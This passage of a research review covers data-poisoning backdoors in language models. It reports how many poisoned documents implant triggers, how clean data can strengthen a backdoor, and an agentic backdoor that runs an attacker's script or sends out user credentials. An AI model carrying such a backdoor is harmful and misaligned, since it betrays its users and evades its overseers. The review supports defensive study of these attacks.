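The timing of the backdoor also supports the view that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. In most runs, the backdoor appeared after the model had been trained on between 100 and 250 of them, however much clean text came in between. Models with 500 poisoned documents in their data reached that point earlier in training than models with 250.

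Souly and colleagues then tried to implant a different behaviour in Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had also released copies saved during its training. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

The number was not always 250. In one test, Pythia learned the switch from four batches of purely poisoned text, or about 4,100 passages at 1,024 per batch, whether these came a quarter of the way through training or near the end. Packing the poison together probably wasted much of it, because other tests suggested that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and a batch counts as one step however much poison it contains.

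The number's practical importance is also debatable. Anthropic argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, since someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. The experiment with the 72 models didn't test that claim, because all the poisoned documents were made the same way.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, and some of it comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might join. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and received a helpful answer. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the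 number of poisoned examples:

$$
\text{success rate} = 0.86 \; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
$$

By this formula, the attack reaches 80% success with about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 (3%) and about 34 among 100,000 (0.034%). The formulas are rough guides at best. The one for the German switch in GPT-3.5 gives 32 to 37 examples for the same success rate, but the experiments it summarises needed 50 to 90.

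The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. So any figure for how much poison is enough applies only to a particular training procedure.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that a more complicated behaviour took many more poisoned examples. Once the system date reaches 2026, their backdoor makes an agent issue the command the user asked for and also send the user's credentials to the attacker. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a run as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time.

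No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often succeeded. Chance played a large part near this boundary, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

The proportion of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The study is good evidence that a backdoor requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, but weaker evidence that the amount of clean data doesn't matter, because the largest clean set was only four times the size of the smallest.

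### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger, so the number of poisoned examples is not all that matters. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and answered everyone else in English.

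Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Suppose the task is a feature of strength 3 and the trigger a feature of strength 1, and training finds the smallest weights that fit the data:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{poison only:} \quad & 3w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} = 1 && \Rightarrow \quad w_{\text{task}} = 0.3, \;\; w_{\text{trigger}} = 0.1 \\
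\text{with clean data:} \quad & 3w_{\text{task}} = 0 \text{ as well} && \Rightarrow \quad w_{\text{task}} = 0, \;\; w_{\text{trigger}} = 1
\end{aligned}
$$

If Michael now asks for a short story, the task is absent, so only the trigger's weight counts, and clean data has raised that weight from 0.1 to 1.

The effect also occurs in image classifiers. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch made the classifier read other digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%. The BadNets recipe already included this contrast, because it kept the original images in the training set alongside the triggered copies. Schuster and colleagues likewise added examples of secure code when they wanted to target a single project.

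The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison. In a test that taught a model to write like someone from the 19th century, 600 poisoned examples among about 20,000 worked 77% of the time, but 100 in a dataset of the same size worked only 8% of the time. A developer therefore cannot rely on dilution as a defence, and may underestimate a suspicious batch of data by testing it on its own.

The share of poison seems a more natural measure for an attacker who just wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data of which a share $\varepsilon$ was corrupted and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It followed a power law:

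$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

In a simple theory, $a$ would be 2, so doubling the share would quadruple the damage. This is because clean training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A little poison shifts the weights in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which raises the loss in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but informative examples in the training data. Because the researchers compared models trained on equal amounts of text, the share and the number of corrupted tokens rose together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the damage.

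### Harmful behaviour

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex backdoors need more data, and whether any of them survive realistic safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly points out that the 250 documents taught a model to write gibberish, which is very different from teaching one of today's largest models to find and steal data.

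A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a seriously harmful backdoor, which makes an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents. The attacker can change the script at any time.

The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. One imitated a conversation in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the attacker's command. The other stated this rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. They also compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type without the attacker's help.

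The table shows what percentage of the time the backdoor worked after all training, when documents stating the rule made up 0.1% of the pre-training data.

| Weights | File path as trigger | Unusual characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but it makes the percentages look high because each attempt adds another chance of success, as it did for the coding agent that leaked passwords. Documents that stated the rule worked much better than imitation conversations, which reached only 3.2% in the largest model with the file path and 0% with the unusual characters.

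In this experiment, 0.1% of the data was 100 million tokens, which an attacker would find hard to supply. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the unusual characters worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues needed slightly less poisoned text to make models of every size write gibberish. Part of the gap may be due to the later training, which the gibberish models did not go through, and the 1.4% comes from a single model. Still, the result is a strong reason not to apply the figure of 250 documents to harmful agents.

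The results also don't show whether a harmful backdoor needs a fixed share of poisoned documents or a fixed number. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was the same number of documents for each.

### Larger models and later training

Nobody has published a test of a fixed number of poisoned documents on a model close in size to today's largest. The available evidence suggests that size won't protect them. Souly and colleagues found no increase in the number of poisoned documents needed up to 13 billion weights, and larger models generally learn from fewer examples. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison, but their largest had only 4 billion weights, so any conclusion about models hundreds of times that size is an extrapolation.

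Later training had mixed effects on these backdoors, much as it did on those in *Sleeper Agents*. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5, 100 such examples reduced the rate of switching to German to below 30%, and in Pythia the training almost eliminated the switching. Continued pre-training on clean text also slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia.

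Developers often adjust a model further with preference data, pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker who may poison both the fine-tuning and preference data. Poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time with the trigger and almost never appeared without it. Training on clean preference data with a standard method called DPO then deactivated the backdoor, so an attacker with access only to the fine-tuning data would have failed.

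DPO didn't deactivate the backdoor in the agents that Hu and colleagues built. With the file path as the trigger, the backdoor in the largest model worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. They suggest that the poisoned documents taught the model a supposed fact about when to run the command, and that learning to use tools didn't correct it. This explanation fits the results with German, where the later training worked directly against the hidden behaviour, but it doesn't explain why clean preference data deactivated the backdoor in the other experiment.

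Many developers now add a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which they give extra weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues did not include this stage, and its effect on a backdoor planted in pre-training is unknown.
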